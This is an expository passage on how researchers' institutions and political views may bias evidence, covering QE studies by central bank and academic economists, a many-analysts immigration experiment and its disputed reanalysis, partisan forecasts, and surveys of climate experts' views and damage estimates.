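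The original study used ordinary least squares, the standard form of regression, which chooses the line that minimises the squared errors. Squaring gives extreme observations a lot of influence. For example, estimates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 have a mean of 0.4, although four of the five are 0.2 or lower. The median is 0.2, and would still be 0.2 if the largest estimate were 14.

Weale and Wieladek found several extreme estimates in the data, mostly from central bank papers. They first dropped the most extreme ones. Then they restored the full data and tried median regression, which minimises absolute errors instead of squared ones, and a "robust" regression that gives outliers little or no weight. The table shows their results for the scaled peak effects, with the same controls as the original study. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if affiliation made no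 difference.

| Method | Gap for output, in percentage points | Gap for prices, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.15 (p = 0.06) | 0.20 (p = 0.01) |
| Least squares without extreme estimates | 0.10 (p = 0.08) | 0.15 (p = 0.004) |
| Median regression | 0.04 (p = 0.59) | 0.07 (p = 0.38) |
| Robust regression | 0.00 (p = 1.00) | 0.04 (p = 0.72) |

Dropping the extreme estimates removed only two for output and one for prices. The price estimate and one of the output estimates concern the first American programme, whose size the study may have understated. But scaling can't fully explain why the gaps shrink, because the unscaled gaps shrink too. Under median regression, the gap falls from 0.72 to 0.29 points for output and from 1.28 to 0.57 for prices.

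In their reply, *Fifty Shades of QE: Robust Evidence*, Fabo, Jancokova and colleagues (2023) argue that the extreme estimates deserve their full weight. They point out that least squares does not require normally distributed errors, and that a scientist who studies earthquakes would be foolish to play down the biggest ones. They checked the papers behind the extreme estimates and found credible work, most of it in respectable journals. The five papers with the largest peak effects on output had all appeared in such journals and averaged more than 200 citations. But a good paper's estimate can still produce a misleading figure if someone divides it by too small a programme size.

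The reply also estimates the gap separately at each of 19 points between the smallest and largest effects, for each of eight measures of the effect. Central bankers reported larger effects at 151 of the 152 points. This is weaker evidence than 151 separate results would be, because all the points come from the same few dozen papers and neighbouring points are bound to be similar. Most of the gaps were not statistically significant. The gaps tended to be wider among the largest estimates, which fits Weale and Wieladek's finding that extreme results come mainly from central banks.

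Which method is better depends on the question. A handful of extreme estimates should not determine whether we conclude that a typical central bank paper reports a larger effect than a typical academic one, and the evidence for that conclusion is weak. But there is good reason to include the extreme estimates when studying what policymakers learn from the literature as a whole, since they read those papers too. Fabo and colleagues go further and suggest that influential papers might deserve extra weight. That would be a mistake in a study of accuracy, because central banks helped make these papers influential by citing them.

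Weale and Wieladek reproduced the average gap in the 54 papers from the same data. For a typical paper, the size of the gap is uncertain and could be close to zero. They found the difference in tone with every method they tried, though only with the original word list. They could not apply their robust methods to the results on statistical significance, so that finding remains, though it is based on few papers.

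The career result is less certain than either side suggests. When Weale and Wieladek recalculated the p-values with another standard method in 2022, the number of versions significant at the 5% level fell from six out of twelve to one. They still call the result robust in a later brief, *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023).

### What the gap does to the apparent consensus

Most people learn about this research from speeches and newspapers, where the large estimates are prominent. In 2012 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Fed, said that bond purchases had given the economy "significant help". He cited a simulation by Fed researchers in which the first two rounds raised output by almost 3% and created more than two million jobs. In 2015 the *Financial Times* reported that QE seemed to have worked "by most accounts" and described two studies, one by Weale and one by John Williams, president of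 the San Francisco Fed. Both men were officials of central banks that had carried out the policy.

A careful reader might average all the studies instead of trusting the most prominent ones. But central bankers wrote most of those studies, so the average includes most of the gap:

average = academic average + (central bank share of estimates × gap)

The data contain 38 central bank estimates of the peak effect on output and 15 from other papers, leaving aside five with only a BIS link. The central bank estimates average 1.75% and the others 1.00%, for an overall average of 1.54%. If the number of estimates from each group were reversed, the overall average would be 1.21%. The average peak effect on prices is 1.45%, based on 35 central bank estimates and 13 others, and reversing those numbers would lower it to 0.88%.

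The perceived consensus can therefore change without any economist changing a result. The average of 1.54% could be too high or, if the central bankers are right, too low. More research of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because a thousand new papers with the same share from central banks and the same gap in results would make the average look more precise but leave it at about 1.54%.

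## Do researchers with opposing views get opposing results from the same data?

Sorting by belief changes what an institution's staff think, but it changes the evidence they produce only if their views affect their results. In that case, an institution that attracts like-minded people would also publish evidence that favors their shared views, and a minister reading an estimate would need to ask who employed its author.

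Central bank and academic researchers chose their own questions and data when they studied QE, so the gap between their papers can't show whether opposing views lead to opposing results from the same data. A many-analysts study avoids that problem by giving every team the same question and data.

### One question, 71 teams and 1,253 answers

In 2018 Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke invited social scientists to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. They received results from 158 researchers in 71 teams of one to three people. Most were sociologists (55%) or political scientists (27%). Before anyone analysed the data, each researcher rated their view of their country's immigration laws from 0 (should be tougher) to 6 (should be more relaxed).

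Every team began by reproducing a 2014 study that had found no effect. The teams then extended it in whatever way they thought best, using surveys from 1985 to 2016 that asked people whether the government should provide things like jobs, healthcare and housing. Some teams may have stayed close to the result they had just reproduced, so the experiment could understate how much opposing views can make results differ.

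The organizers converted each result to the change in support, in percentage points, when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −2 means that if the immigrant share rose from 10% to 11%, support would fall from, say, 80% to 78%. The 1,253 estimates clustered around zero, but a tenth were below −7.1 and another tenth above 5.2.

*Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, the organizers' 2022 report on the experiment, concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain these differences. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reanalysed the data and concluded that researchers' views on immigration did matter.

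*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* called a team "pro-immigration" if more than half its members had answered 5 or 6, and "anti-immigration" if at least one had answered 1 or 2, except for two mixed teams with a pro-immigration majority. It called the rest "moderate". The table uses figures from the paper's *Supplementary Materials* (2026). "Large" means in the top or bottom tenth of all the estimates.

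| | Anti-immigration | Moderate | Pro-immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Estimates | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate, in points | −1.9 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| Large, negative and statistically significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Large, positive and statistically significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages of the two opposing groups differ by 3.3 points. When Borjas and Breznau gave each team equal weight and controlled for discipline, statistical skill, experience with the topic and team size, the gap grew to 8.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 15. An 8.5-point difference is enough to move a team from the 16th percentile of the adjusted estimates to the 63rd.

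The anti-immigration group is small because few participants reported anti-immigration views. Nobody answered 0, and only 7.7% answered 1 or 2. Some may have hidden their opinions, since the organizers would see their answers even though the public would not. Borjas and Breznau also compared the pro-immigration teams with all the others, rather than with only the nine anti-immigration teams, and found a statistically significant gap of 4 points.

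If Borjas and Breznau are right, researchers' results leaned towards their policy preferences rather than the answer they had expected. The organizers had also asked the researchers whether they expected immigration to reduce support for social programmes. About 55% thought it would reduce support somewhat, and 37% expected no effect. These expectations had almost no correlation with opinions on immigration law (−0.08) and did not significantly predict a team's average estimate.

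Supporters of immigration could hope to find either that it raises support for social programmes or that it lowers it. Borjas and Breznau treat this support as a sign of social cohesion, so they count a positive effect as favourable to immigration. But a reader commenting on the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state. Most of the participants were academic sociologists and political scientists, so probably few were libertarians of this kind, but the objection makes the link between opinion and result harder to interpret.

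### How a preference could get into an estimate

Borjas and Breznau trace much of the gap to five modelling choices:

- whether to combine the survey questions about jobs, health and so on into one measure of support
- whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net arrivals per year
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for the fact that people surveyed in the same country and year have circumstances in common
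- whether to include every country in the surveys
- whether to include the 2016 survey

None of these choices matters much by itself. For example, pro- and anti-immigration teams both used all the countries in roughly a quarter of their models, compared with 47% for moderate teams. Combinations of choices matter more. The teams used 58 combinations, and only anti-immigration teams used the ones with the lowest average estimates, while only pro-immigration teams used the ones with the highest.

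To measure how much these choices contributed to the gap between the opposing groups, Borjas and Breznau replaced each estimate with the average of all estimates made with the same combination of choices. The gap was then 5.8 points, or 68% of the original 8.5.

That percentage may be too high. There were 58 combinations and only 71 teams, so some combinations were probably used by only one team. The average for such a combination is that team's own average, so it would match the team's result whether or not the five choices caused it.

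The same data could support opposite conclusions in 2022 and 2026 because the two analyses treated modelling choices differently. In 2022 the organizers tested the effect of researchers' views while controlling for how each team had built its model. If views affect results only by influencing those choices, controlling for the choices would hide the effect. Borjas and Breznau therefore left modelling choices out of their main regressions in 2026. This is the right approach if views influence choices, though it can't show that they do.

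No one recorded which models the teams tried and dropped, so we don't know whether anyone deliberately looked for a result that fit their views. Borjas and Breznau suggest a more innocent explanation. Because analysis takes time, a researcher may stop when she reaches a result that makes a good story, while a colleague with different views would find the same result unconvincing and keep going. Both could honestly defend the models they ended up with.

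Four or five other participants also scored each team's model design from 1 to 7, without knowing who had proposed it or what result it gave. Designs from moderate teams scored 0.35 standard deviations above the average, those from anti-immigration teams 0.03 above, and those from pro-immigration teams 0.33 below. Political bias among the reviewers is an unlikely reason for the low pro-immigration scores, since nearly half of the participants strongly favoured looser immigration laws. Lack of skill is also an unlikely reason, since the pro-immigration teams had the most statistical experience of the three groups. But the reviewers may simply have preferred designs that resembled the study they had all just reproduced. Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that an unconventional design could be closer to the truth.

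### Did the analysis leave out four teams?

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error. They say Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines "effectively excluded" 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradict the ideology hypothesis. When they corrected the coding, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant.

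The dispute is about how to control for discipline when many teams span more than one. Borjas and Breznau assigned each team to a category for its lead author's discipline. They added categories for mixed pairs and for several kinds of three-person team, such as two sociologists led by a political scientist. A regression with these controls compares teams only with others in the same categories, so the results of a team that is alone in a category can't affect the estimated influence of ideology.

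Suppose two teams of sociologists take part, a pro-immigration team that reports an effect of 3 and an anti-immigration team that reports −5. The only team of psychologists is anti-immigration and reports 6. If the psychologists have their own category, the estimated gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams is 3 − (−5) = 8 points, whatever the psychologists report. If they share a category with the sociologists, the two anti-immigration teams average 0.5 and the gap falls to 2.5 points.

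The psychologists' results would still be in the data set and counted as observations. Auspurg and Brüderl wrote in an earlier version of *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* that the four teams' data "were excluded". Their later wording, "effectively excluded", is more accurate.

Borjas and Breznau had tried other ways of coding academic discipline before the dispute began. The table shows the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams under each coding.

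| Control for discipline | Gap, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no other controls | 5 | 3 |
| Lead author's discipline only | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Main analysis | 8.5 | 3.1 |
| Every combination of disciplines (28 categories) | 8.0 | 3.2 |

The last row is little help against the criticism, because dividing 71 teams among 28 categories probably isolates even more of them. The second row is a better defence because it uses only six disciplines, which should isolate fewer teams, though it might still isolate some. The gap in that row is smaller than in the main analysis but still statistically significant.

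The first row shows a different weakness. Without controls, the gap is not statistically significant, and there is almost no association on the simpler measure of a team's average opinion. Controls usually shrink an association, but here they strengthened it, a pattern known as suppression. Suppression can be genuine. For example, if sociologists tended to favour immigration and also to use methods that gave low estimates, a comparison that ignored discipline would hide some of the effect of their views. But *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* quotes Auspurg and Brüderl's warning that suppression is rare and often indicates a badly specified model. Borjas and Breznau give a general reason to control for discipline, that training shapes both methods and political opinions, but they don't explain why doing so should make the gap larger.

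Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the 2022 report. When they used the 2022 approach, they again found an effect indistinguishable from zero. Only three of the 84 models they ran gave a positive and statistically significant association. Those three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

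Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models of their own and found a significant effect in 88%, using the looser threshold of p < 0.10. These totals don't mean much by themselves because each side varied some choices and kept others fixed. Hundreds of models that share a disputed choice don't test that choice independently.

In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say that their conclusions need no correction. In another version, dated 23 June 2026, they add that their critics have published checks of more than ten studies and found every one fragile, which they take as a sign of bias. That record is weak evidence about this case, because people who check others' work may choose studies they already suspect, and because anyone can examine the four teams directly.

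Both sides may be partly right. Borjas and Breznau's supplement describes the categories they used, so it is probably wrong to call a deliberate choice an error. But there is no obviously correct way to classify a team of two sociologists and an economist, and a finding about researchers in general shouldn't depend on that classification.

Losing statistical significance doesn't reduce the best estimate to zero either. In *The new rule in economics*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) mocked Borjas and Breznau's reply for giving a star, the usual mark of statistical significance, to results with p < 0.20. He would have preferred them to say openly that their data are noisy. He also notes that a noisy estimate can still be evidence of an effect's direction if no one selected it for its result. The two sides dispute whether anyone did. The experiment suggests that researchers' preferences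 may affect their estimates, but the evidence is not strong enough to establish that they do.

### Published estimates, borrowed names and growth forecasts

*Political Language in Economics* (2024), by Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu, covers published research rather than a low-stakes exercise. They trained a computer model to predict economists' politics from the phrases in their academic articles, using economists whose campaign donations or petition signatures showed their politics. They found that economists' published estimates tended to support the policies favoured by their predicted side.

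Their most striking example concerns how strongly high earners' reported income responds to tax. In a standard formula, the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is

rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

where *e* is the percentage rise in reported income when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar, and *a* depends on how income is distributed at the top. Going from the most left-wing to the most right-wing authors lowers the implied best rate from 84% to 58%. If *a* is 1.5, a common value for the United States, those rates correspond to responses of about 0.13 and 0.48.

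This compares the two extremes, so the difference between a typical Democrat and a typical Republican would be smaller. The economists also used different data and methods, and their findings could have shaped their politics rather than the reverse. An economist who keeps finding that high taxes discourage work, for example, may move to the right.

*Who Said or What Said?*, by Mohsen Javdani and Ha-Joon Chang, ruled out that kind of reverse influence by using random assignment. It asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries how far they agreed with statements by prominent economists, and randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, a less mainstream one or nobody. The wording was identical, but agreement fell when the mainstream name was replaced or removed. Agreement with one statement criticizing the use of mathematics in economics was about 12% lower when it was attributed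 to its real author, John Maynard Keynes, than when it was attributed to Kenneth Arrow.

Some of that difference may be reasonable, because Arrow was a leading mathematical economist and criticism of mathematical methods would be more surprising, and perhaps more persuasive, coming from him. But 82% of the participants said that people should judge a statement only by its content, and by that standard they were making a mistake.

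Researchers' political views can also bias how they review one another's work. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two versions of a paper on students who had occupied a campus building. The versions were identical except that the activists had either higher or lower well-being than other students. Left-leaning reviewers gave better marks to the version in which the activists had higher well-being. In a later Norwegian experiment, researchers rated the design of a fictitious study more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. A group of like-minded reviewers could therefore filter evidence to suit their views, even if every author was impartial.

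Researchers can match private forecasters' predictions to each forecaster's politics, which they can't do with the Fed's joint forecasts. For *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Benjamin Kay, Aeimit Lakdawala and Jane Ryngaert linked participants in a *Wall Street Journal* survey to their political affiliations. When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters' predictions of economic growth rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to Democrats' predictions. The Republicans' forecasts were also less accurate during those periods, so better insight doesn't explain their extra optimism.

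The forecasters showed no such partisan gap for inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this by the quality of the evidence. A sensible forecaster combines a prior with new data and gives the prior more weight when the data are poor:

forecast = w × prior + (1 − w) × data

Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 3%, another expects 2%, and the latest data point to 2.5%. If the data are noisy enough to justify giving prior expectations a weight of 0.4, the two will forecast 2.7% and 2.3%, a gap of 0.4 points. With better data and a weight of 0.1, the gap would be 0.1 points. If this explanation is right, priors should matter most where the evidence is thin, which is also where outsiders most need experts' advice.

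### How large is the effect beside ordinary disagreement?

In the immigration experiment, researchers who agreed about policy still disagreed widely about the result. Even in Borjas and Breznau's preferred analysis, a team's views and all the control variables together explain only about 7% of the variation in the estimates. The 2022 report left more than 90% of the variation unexplained even after accounting for the identified modelling decisions. Only about 9% of estimates from pro-immigration teams and 16% of those from anti-immigration teams were both large and statistically significant.

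The 8.5-point gap is large compared with the 12.3 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates, but it explains little of the variation because only nine teams were anti-immigration and teams with the same views differed so much. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the true gap is smaller and could be zero. A reader who knew a team's politics would therefore learn very little about the result of any one analysis.

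A small effect of this kind can still matter when many studies lean the same way, because averaging tends to cancel the random part of the differences between analysts but not a shared lean. Suppose independent studies of one question typically miss the truth by 10 points in either direction, and researchers at North also lean 2 points upwards. In a single study, the random error is much larger than the lean. In the average of 100 North studies, the random error is about 10/√100 = 1 point, and the lean is still 2. If half the studies came from a rival institute that leaned 2 points downwards, the leans would cancel.

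## How do views of climate change differ among scientists, forecasters, petroleum professionals and economists?

Economists at central banks and universities have much the same training, but the people who give professional opinions on climate change include physicists, weather forecasters, oil geologists and economists. When their institutions disagree, the cause may be differences in training as well as in belief.

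The members of the American Meteorological Society (AMS) include climate researchers, oceanographers and television forecasters. *Meteorologists' Views About Global Warming* (Stenhouse, Maibach and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of a survey emailed to 7,062 members from December 2011, to which 1,854 (26.3%) replied. The questions were whether global warming was happening and, if so, what had caused it over the past 150 years. Of all respondents, 52% said it was happening and that human activity was the main cause. Of the climate scientists who published mainly on climate change, 93% said humans had contributed to it.

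The 52% and the 93% describe different groups of people and measure different beliefs. The 93% consists of 78% who thought humans had caused most of the warming, 10% who thought human and natural causes had contributed equally, and 5% who had first answered that scientists did not know enough to say. The researchers later emailed everyone who gave that answer to ask whether human activity had contributed at all, and added those who said yes. The table gives both measures for each group. The 73% for all members is the sum of the published shares.

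| Members | People | Mostly human | At least some human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientists, publishing mostly on climate change | 124 | 78% | 93% |
| Climate scientists, publishing mostly on other topics | 82 | 71% | 93% |
| Climate scientists, not publishing | 26 | 38% | 65% |
| Meteorologists, publishing mostly on climate change | 61 | 61% | 79% |
| Meteorologists, publishing mostly on other topics | 501 | 57% | 78% |
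| Meteorologists, not publishing | 641 | 35% | 59% |
| All members, including other fields | 1,821 | 52% | 73% |

Among all members, 52% said climate change was mostly human-caused, compared with 78% of publishing climate specialists. Including specialists who accepted any human contribution raises agreement to 93%, 41 points above the figure for all members. The choice of group accounts for 26 of those points if we change the group first and 20 if we change the measure first, or between about half and two thirds of the difference. NCSE's *What Meteorologists Think About Climate Change* reports that the Heartland Institute, which disputes mainstream climate science, publicised only the 52% figure.

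Both figures are approximate. Sceptical members may have been less likely to respond because they felt unwelcome in the AMS, or more likely to respond because they wanted to be heard. Compared with a 2005 survey of members, the sample also had higher shares of people with doctorates (52% against 38%) and people employed in research (41% against 31%). Since researchers were more convinced than forecasters, the share of the whole membership who thought warming was mostly human-caused may have been below 52%.

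The question's wording could have had the opposite effect. It asked about the past 150 years, but the evidence for human causes is much stronger for the past 50, so a well-informed scientist had a reason to choose a weaker answer. Six respondents wrote that they would have answered differently about the past 50 years.

When the AMS and George Mason University surveyed members again in January 2016, they this time asked about the last 50 years. The American Meteorological Society (2016) reported that 67% attributed climate change mostly or entirely to human activity. We can't attribute the whole 15-point rise from 52% to members changing their minds, because the question had changed. The researchers also sent up to five reminders and got 4,092 replies, according to the summary reproduced by Curry (2016) in *New AMS members survey on climate change*. For the earlier survey, they sent two reminders.

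Members' own accounts are better evidence that opinion changed. In 2016, 17% said they had changed their minds over the previous five years, and 87% of these (about 15% of all respondents) had become more convinced of human-caused climate change. Two thirds of those who had changed their minds cited new peer-reviewed research, though people may not remember accurately what persuaded them.

Television forecasters seem to have been more sceptical than the rest of the profession. In an earlier survey of them, described by Maibach, Mazzone and colleagues, 29% attributed climate change mostly to natural events, compared with 5% of members in the 2014 study. Differences in the surveys' dates and wording may explain part of that gap.

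### Why members who saw a consensus tended to share it

AMS members' estimates of how many climate scientists believe in human-caused global warming predicted their own views better than their expertise did. Stenhouse and colleagues asked members what proportion of climate scientists think human-caused global warming is happening. They also recorded each member's political ideology and how much conflict over global warming the member saw within the AMS. They scored expertise from 0 to 5, based on field, highest degree and recent publications, and tested how well each factor predicted members' opinions while holding the others constant.

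Perceived consensus best predicted how certain members were that the world was warming and whether they blamed mostly human activity. Political ideology came next, with liberals more convinced than conservatives. The two predicted equally well how much harm members expected. George Mason University, where Stenhouse and Maibach worked, ranks the factors as consensus, ideology, expertise and then perceived conflict. That order is right for certainty, but perceived conflict predicted views on cause and harm slightly better than expertise did. Together with age and other personal details, the four factors explained 37% of the variation in certainty and 29% of the variation in expected harm.

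The link between belief and perceived consensus has at least three possible explanations. One is that members take their colleagues' opinions as a guide, as the public does. Stenhouse and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people about the scientific consensus made them more likely to accept that the world was warming.

A forecaster's own beliefs could also shape the estimate. One who doubts that humans are warming the planet may assume that many climate scientists privately doubt it too. If he works among other doubters, he will have heard plenty of evidence for that assumption. The experts at South similarly judged the whole field by their own institute.

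Knowledge of climate research could also explain both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused warming. Someone who follows the research is more likely to know the right answer to the question about consensus and to know the evidence for human causes. A score from 0 to 5 can't distinguish a forecaster who reads climate journals every week from one with the same degree who never reads them. The apparent effect of perceived consensus may therefore reflect knowledge that the expertise score didn't measure.

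Stenhouse and colleagues surveyed each member only once, so they could not separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by telling a random half of the members how many climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change, then checking whether their views changed. The link with perceived conflict is just as ambiguous. Members who noticed conflict may have moved to a moderate position, or sceptics may have noticed it because they were on the losing side.

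The evidence is also mixed on whether scientists' politics predict their views on climate change. Stenhouse and colleagues cite a survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which about 94% of liberals and 44% of conservatives thought humans had caused most global warming. However, they also cite a study in which scientists' politics predicted their views on climate policy but not on the basic science.

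### Engineers and geoscientists in Alberta

Lianne Lefsrud and Renate Meyer's *Science or Science Fiction?* (2012) examines professionals whose livelihoods depend more directly on fossil fuels. It uses survey responses from 1,077 members of the professional association for engineers and geoscientists in Alberta, the centre of Canada's oil industry. Most of the association's members work for petroleum companies or their regulators, and 84% of the respondents were engineers, according to Scholars and Rogues' *Heartland Institute’s James Taylor falsely claims a new study rejects climate consensus*.

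Lefsrud and Meyer identified five positions, each combining a belief about the causes of climate change with an attitude to policy. About 8% of respondents did not fit any of the five. The descriptions are based on a University of Alberta summary. The Kyoto Protocol is the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries.

| Position | Share | Cause of climate change | Attitude to policy |
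|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with Kyoto | 36% | Human | Supports regulation and the Kyoto Protocol |
| Nature is overwhelming | 24% | Natural cycles | Little that people do would have any effect |
| Fatalists | 17% | Both | Change is inevitable |
| Economic responsibility | 10% | Both | Protect the economy first |
| Regulation activists | 5% | Both | Regulate emissions, though Kyoto will fail |

Fatalists and regulation activists held similar views on the causes of climate change but took opposite positions on what to do about it. A poll that asked only about the Kyoto Protocol would have grouped the regulation activists, who wanted stricter and broader rules, with people who wanted no rules at all.

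Among the respondents, geoscientists were more critical of regulation than other members, and people in senior industry posts opposed it more than their juniors did. Lefsrud and Meyer point out that opponents of regulation therefore tended to have more influence over policy than supporters of Kyoto. The difference by seniority could arise because petroleum companies promote people who oppose regulation, because senior staff have more to lose from it, or because older professionals hold different views wherever they work. A single survey can't show which explanation is right, and the same problem applies to the similar party imbalance among leaders at the Federal Reserve.

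After a *Forbes* columnist presented the results as the opinion of most scientists, Lefsrud and Meyer replied that their study "is not a representative survey". They wanted to map the arguments that professionals use, which requires a varied sample, not to measure how common each argument is. They objected even to sentences that begin "respondents believe". They also said the columnist had misread the sample, because most respondents thought humans played at least some part in climate change. The shares in the table therefore show that all five positions existed in one profession, but we can't use them to estimate opinion among petroleum professionals, let alone scientists.

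### How much damage do economists and natural scientists expect?

Natural scientists and economists have disagreed more about what global warming will cost than about whether humans are causing it. In the early 1990s William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, interviewed 19 experts about the cost. In the abstract of *Expert opinion on climate change* (Nordhaus, 1994), he called both the range of their estimates and the difference between mainstream economists and natural scientists "enormous".

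Roughgarden and Schneider (1999) report in *Climate Change Policy* that, for a rise of 3°C by 2090, two respondents expected world output to fall by less than 0.3% and two expected it to fall by more than 15%. The natural scientists were far more pessimistic than the mainstream economists, with environmental economists in between. But the comparison included only three natural scientists and eight mainstream economists, so choosing three different scientists could have changed the result a lot.

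This is sorting by discipline, and it need not involve party politics. One likely reason for the gap is that the disciplines count different kinds of damage. Respondents who expected heavy damage also expected more of it to fall outside the national accounts, which leave out losses such as extinct species. Economists' damage estimates have also typically assumed that the climate will not pass a tipping point, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, before 2100, though climate scientists have identified several that it could pass before then.

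When disciplines disagree this much, the average depends heavily on how many people from each discipline are surveyed. Suppose eight economists each expect a loss of 1% and three scientists each expect 12%. The average is (8 × 1 + 3 × 12) / 11 = 4%, which none of them expects. With eight scientists and three economists, it would be 9%. Roughgarden and Schneider cite some researchers who argue that analysts should report such groups separately, but they pooled most of their own results because the groups were so small. In MacroBusiness' *Dr Keen* (2020), the economist Steve Keen complains that pooled surveys diluted scientists' extreme warnings with economists' optimism. Another economist could equally complain that the scientists' pessimism inflated the average.

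They used the pooled answers to recalculate a carbon tax. Nordhaus's own model of the climate and the economy, DICE, originally used this formula for damage, where *T* is the rise in temperature in degrees Celsius:

share of world output lost = 0.0133 × (T / 3)²

In the model's damage formula, a rise of 3°C costs 1.33% of output, and a rise of 6°C costs four times as much. With this formula, the best tax for 1995 was about $5 per ton of carbon. Roughgarden and Schneider then ran the model a thousand times, drawing the damage each time from the range of opinions in Nordhaus's survey. A quarter of the runs gave a 1995 tax of at least $50 per ton.

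Only about a third of the increase in the average tax came from the experts' higher average estimate of damage. The rest came from the model's uneven response to extreme estimates. A very low estimate can cut a $5 tax by only $5, while a very high one can add well over $100. A few pessimists can therefore raise the recommended tax much more than they raise the average estimate of damage.

Newer surveys have asked many more economists. For *The Wisdom of the Economic Crowd* (2016), Howard and Sylvan invited 1,103 people who had published climate papers in leading economics and environmental economics journals, and 365 replied. The table compares their answers with those of Nordhaus's panel for 3°C of warming by 2090, with medians in brackets.

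| | Nordhaus's panel | Howard and Sylvan's economists |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19, from several disciplines | 365 |
| Expected loss of world output | 3.6% (1.9%) | 10.2% (5.5%) |
| Chance of losing at least 25% of output | 4.8% (0.5%) | 22% (10%) |

The economists Howard and Sylvan surveyed in 2015 expected larger losses than Nordhaus's earlier panel, which included natural scientists, but part of the increase may come from a difference in the questions. Howard and Sylvan asked respondents to include harms that have no market price, and they say Nordhaus asked only about market losses. Roughgarden and Schneider, however, treat his survey as covering both. If Howard and Sylvan are right, the two surveys' estimates are not directly comparable.

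Economists who had published in general economics journals expected an average loss of 7.1%, compared with 11.5% for those who had published in environmental economics journals. This may be because worried economists choose to specialise in the environment, or because specialists become worried by what they learn. Howard and Sylvan concede that leading journals might not publish the full range of opinion, and two thirds of the authors they invited did not reply.

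Even the lower of those averages was well above the damage in the three models, built by four economists, that the US government then used to price carbon emissions. For 3°C of warming, the loss in the models was 2.4%, 1.12% and roughly zero. About half of the surveyed economists (51%) thought the resulting official price of $37 per ton of carbon dioxide was too low, and 8% thought it was too high. Howard and Sylvan are not neutral, since they work for the Institute for Policy Integrity, a New York University think tank, and argue that the government undervalues climate protection. Even so, the models were a poor guide to what climate economists thought.

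In a larger survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), 738 of 2,169 invited economists took part. They widely agreed that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. Both newer surveys covered only economists, so they don't show whether the gap with natural scientists has closed.

### Who counts as a climate expert?

Agreement about the cause of warming is highest among people who publish research on it. In a 2009 survey by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 82% of Earth scientists thought humans had contributed to global warming, compared with 97% of climate specialists who published mainly on climate change. When Doran and others repeated the survey for *Consensus revisited* (Myers and colleagues, 2021), 91% of 2,780 Earth scientists said the planet was warming mostly because of human activity, as did 98.7% of the 153 whose publications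 confirmed their climate expertise.

That 98.7% is well above the 78% of publishing climate specialists in the AMS who gave the equivalent answer. Respondents to the later survey had nearly eight more years of evidence to draw on and were not asked about the past 150 years. The later survey also checked respondents' expertise, while the AMS survey relied on members' self-descriptions.

In the AMS survey, the share who thought warming was mostly human-caused depended heavily on which respondents were counted, even though the question was the same. It was 78% among climate scientists who publish mainly on climate change, 73% among people in any field who publish mainly on climate change, about 64% among those who publish on any subject, and 52% among all respondents.

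Measuring expertise by publications would leave out sceptics if journals rejected their papers, but the AMS survey contains some evidence against this bias. Meteorologists who published mostly on other subjects were much more likely than non-publishing meteorologists to think warming was mostly caused by humans (57% against 35%), even though most of their careers did not depend on climate journals. The two groups may still have differed in other ways, such as politics or employer.

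Defining experts by their training instead would cause different errors. The climate researcher Roy Spencer, himself a sceptic, points out in *One-Third of AMS Members Don't Agree with Climate Change Orthodoxy* (2016) that most older climate researchers trained as meteorologists. A rule that admitted only people with climate degrees would exclude many who had spent their careers on the subject. Letting people decide for themselves whether they are experts is also risky. In the 2016 survey, 37% of AMS members, including Spencer, called themselves climate experts.

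Different groups of experts sometimes give the same average answer. Howard and Sylvan describe a 2001 survey in which the economist Martin Weitzman asked roughly 2,160 economists what discount rate to use for climate change. The discount rate sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 4% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $2 today, and at 2%, about $14. The average answer was about 4%, both in the full survey and among a group of 50 eminent economists.

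When the economist Robert Pindyck surveyed experts about the cost of emitting a ton of carbon dioxide, the result depended heavily on whose answers he counted. The full set of answers implied a cost of $200 or more. When he removed the extreme answers and kept only experts who were confident in their own, the estimate fell to between $80 and $100. Confidence is a questionable test, though, because experts who understand how uncertain the damage is may be less confident.

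People who study the cause of recent warming are the natural group to ask about it, but no single group has all the expertise needed to estimate the cost of future warming. An economist can estimate what farmers will spend on irrigation but has to ask a glaciologist how likely an ice sheet is to collapse, and the glaciologist can't estimate the value of the cities that would flood.

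## How did separate institutions change what people thought climate experts believed?

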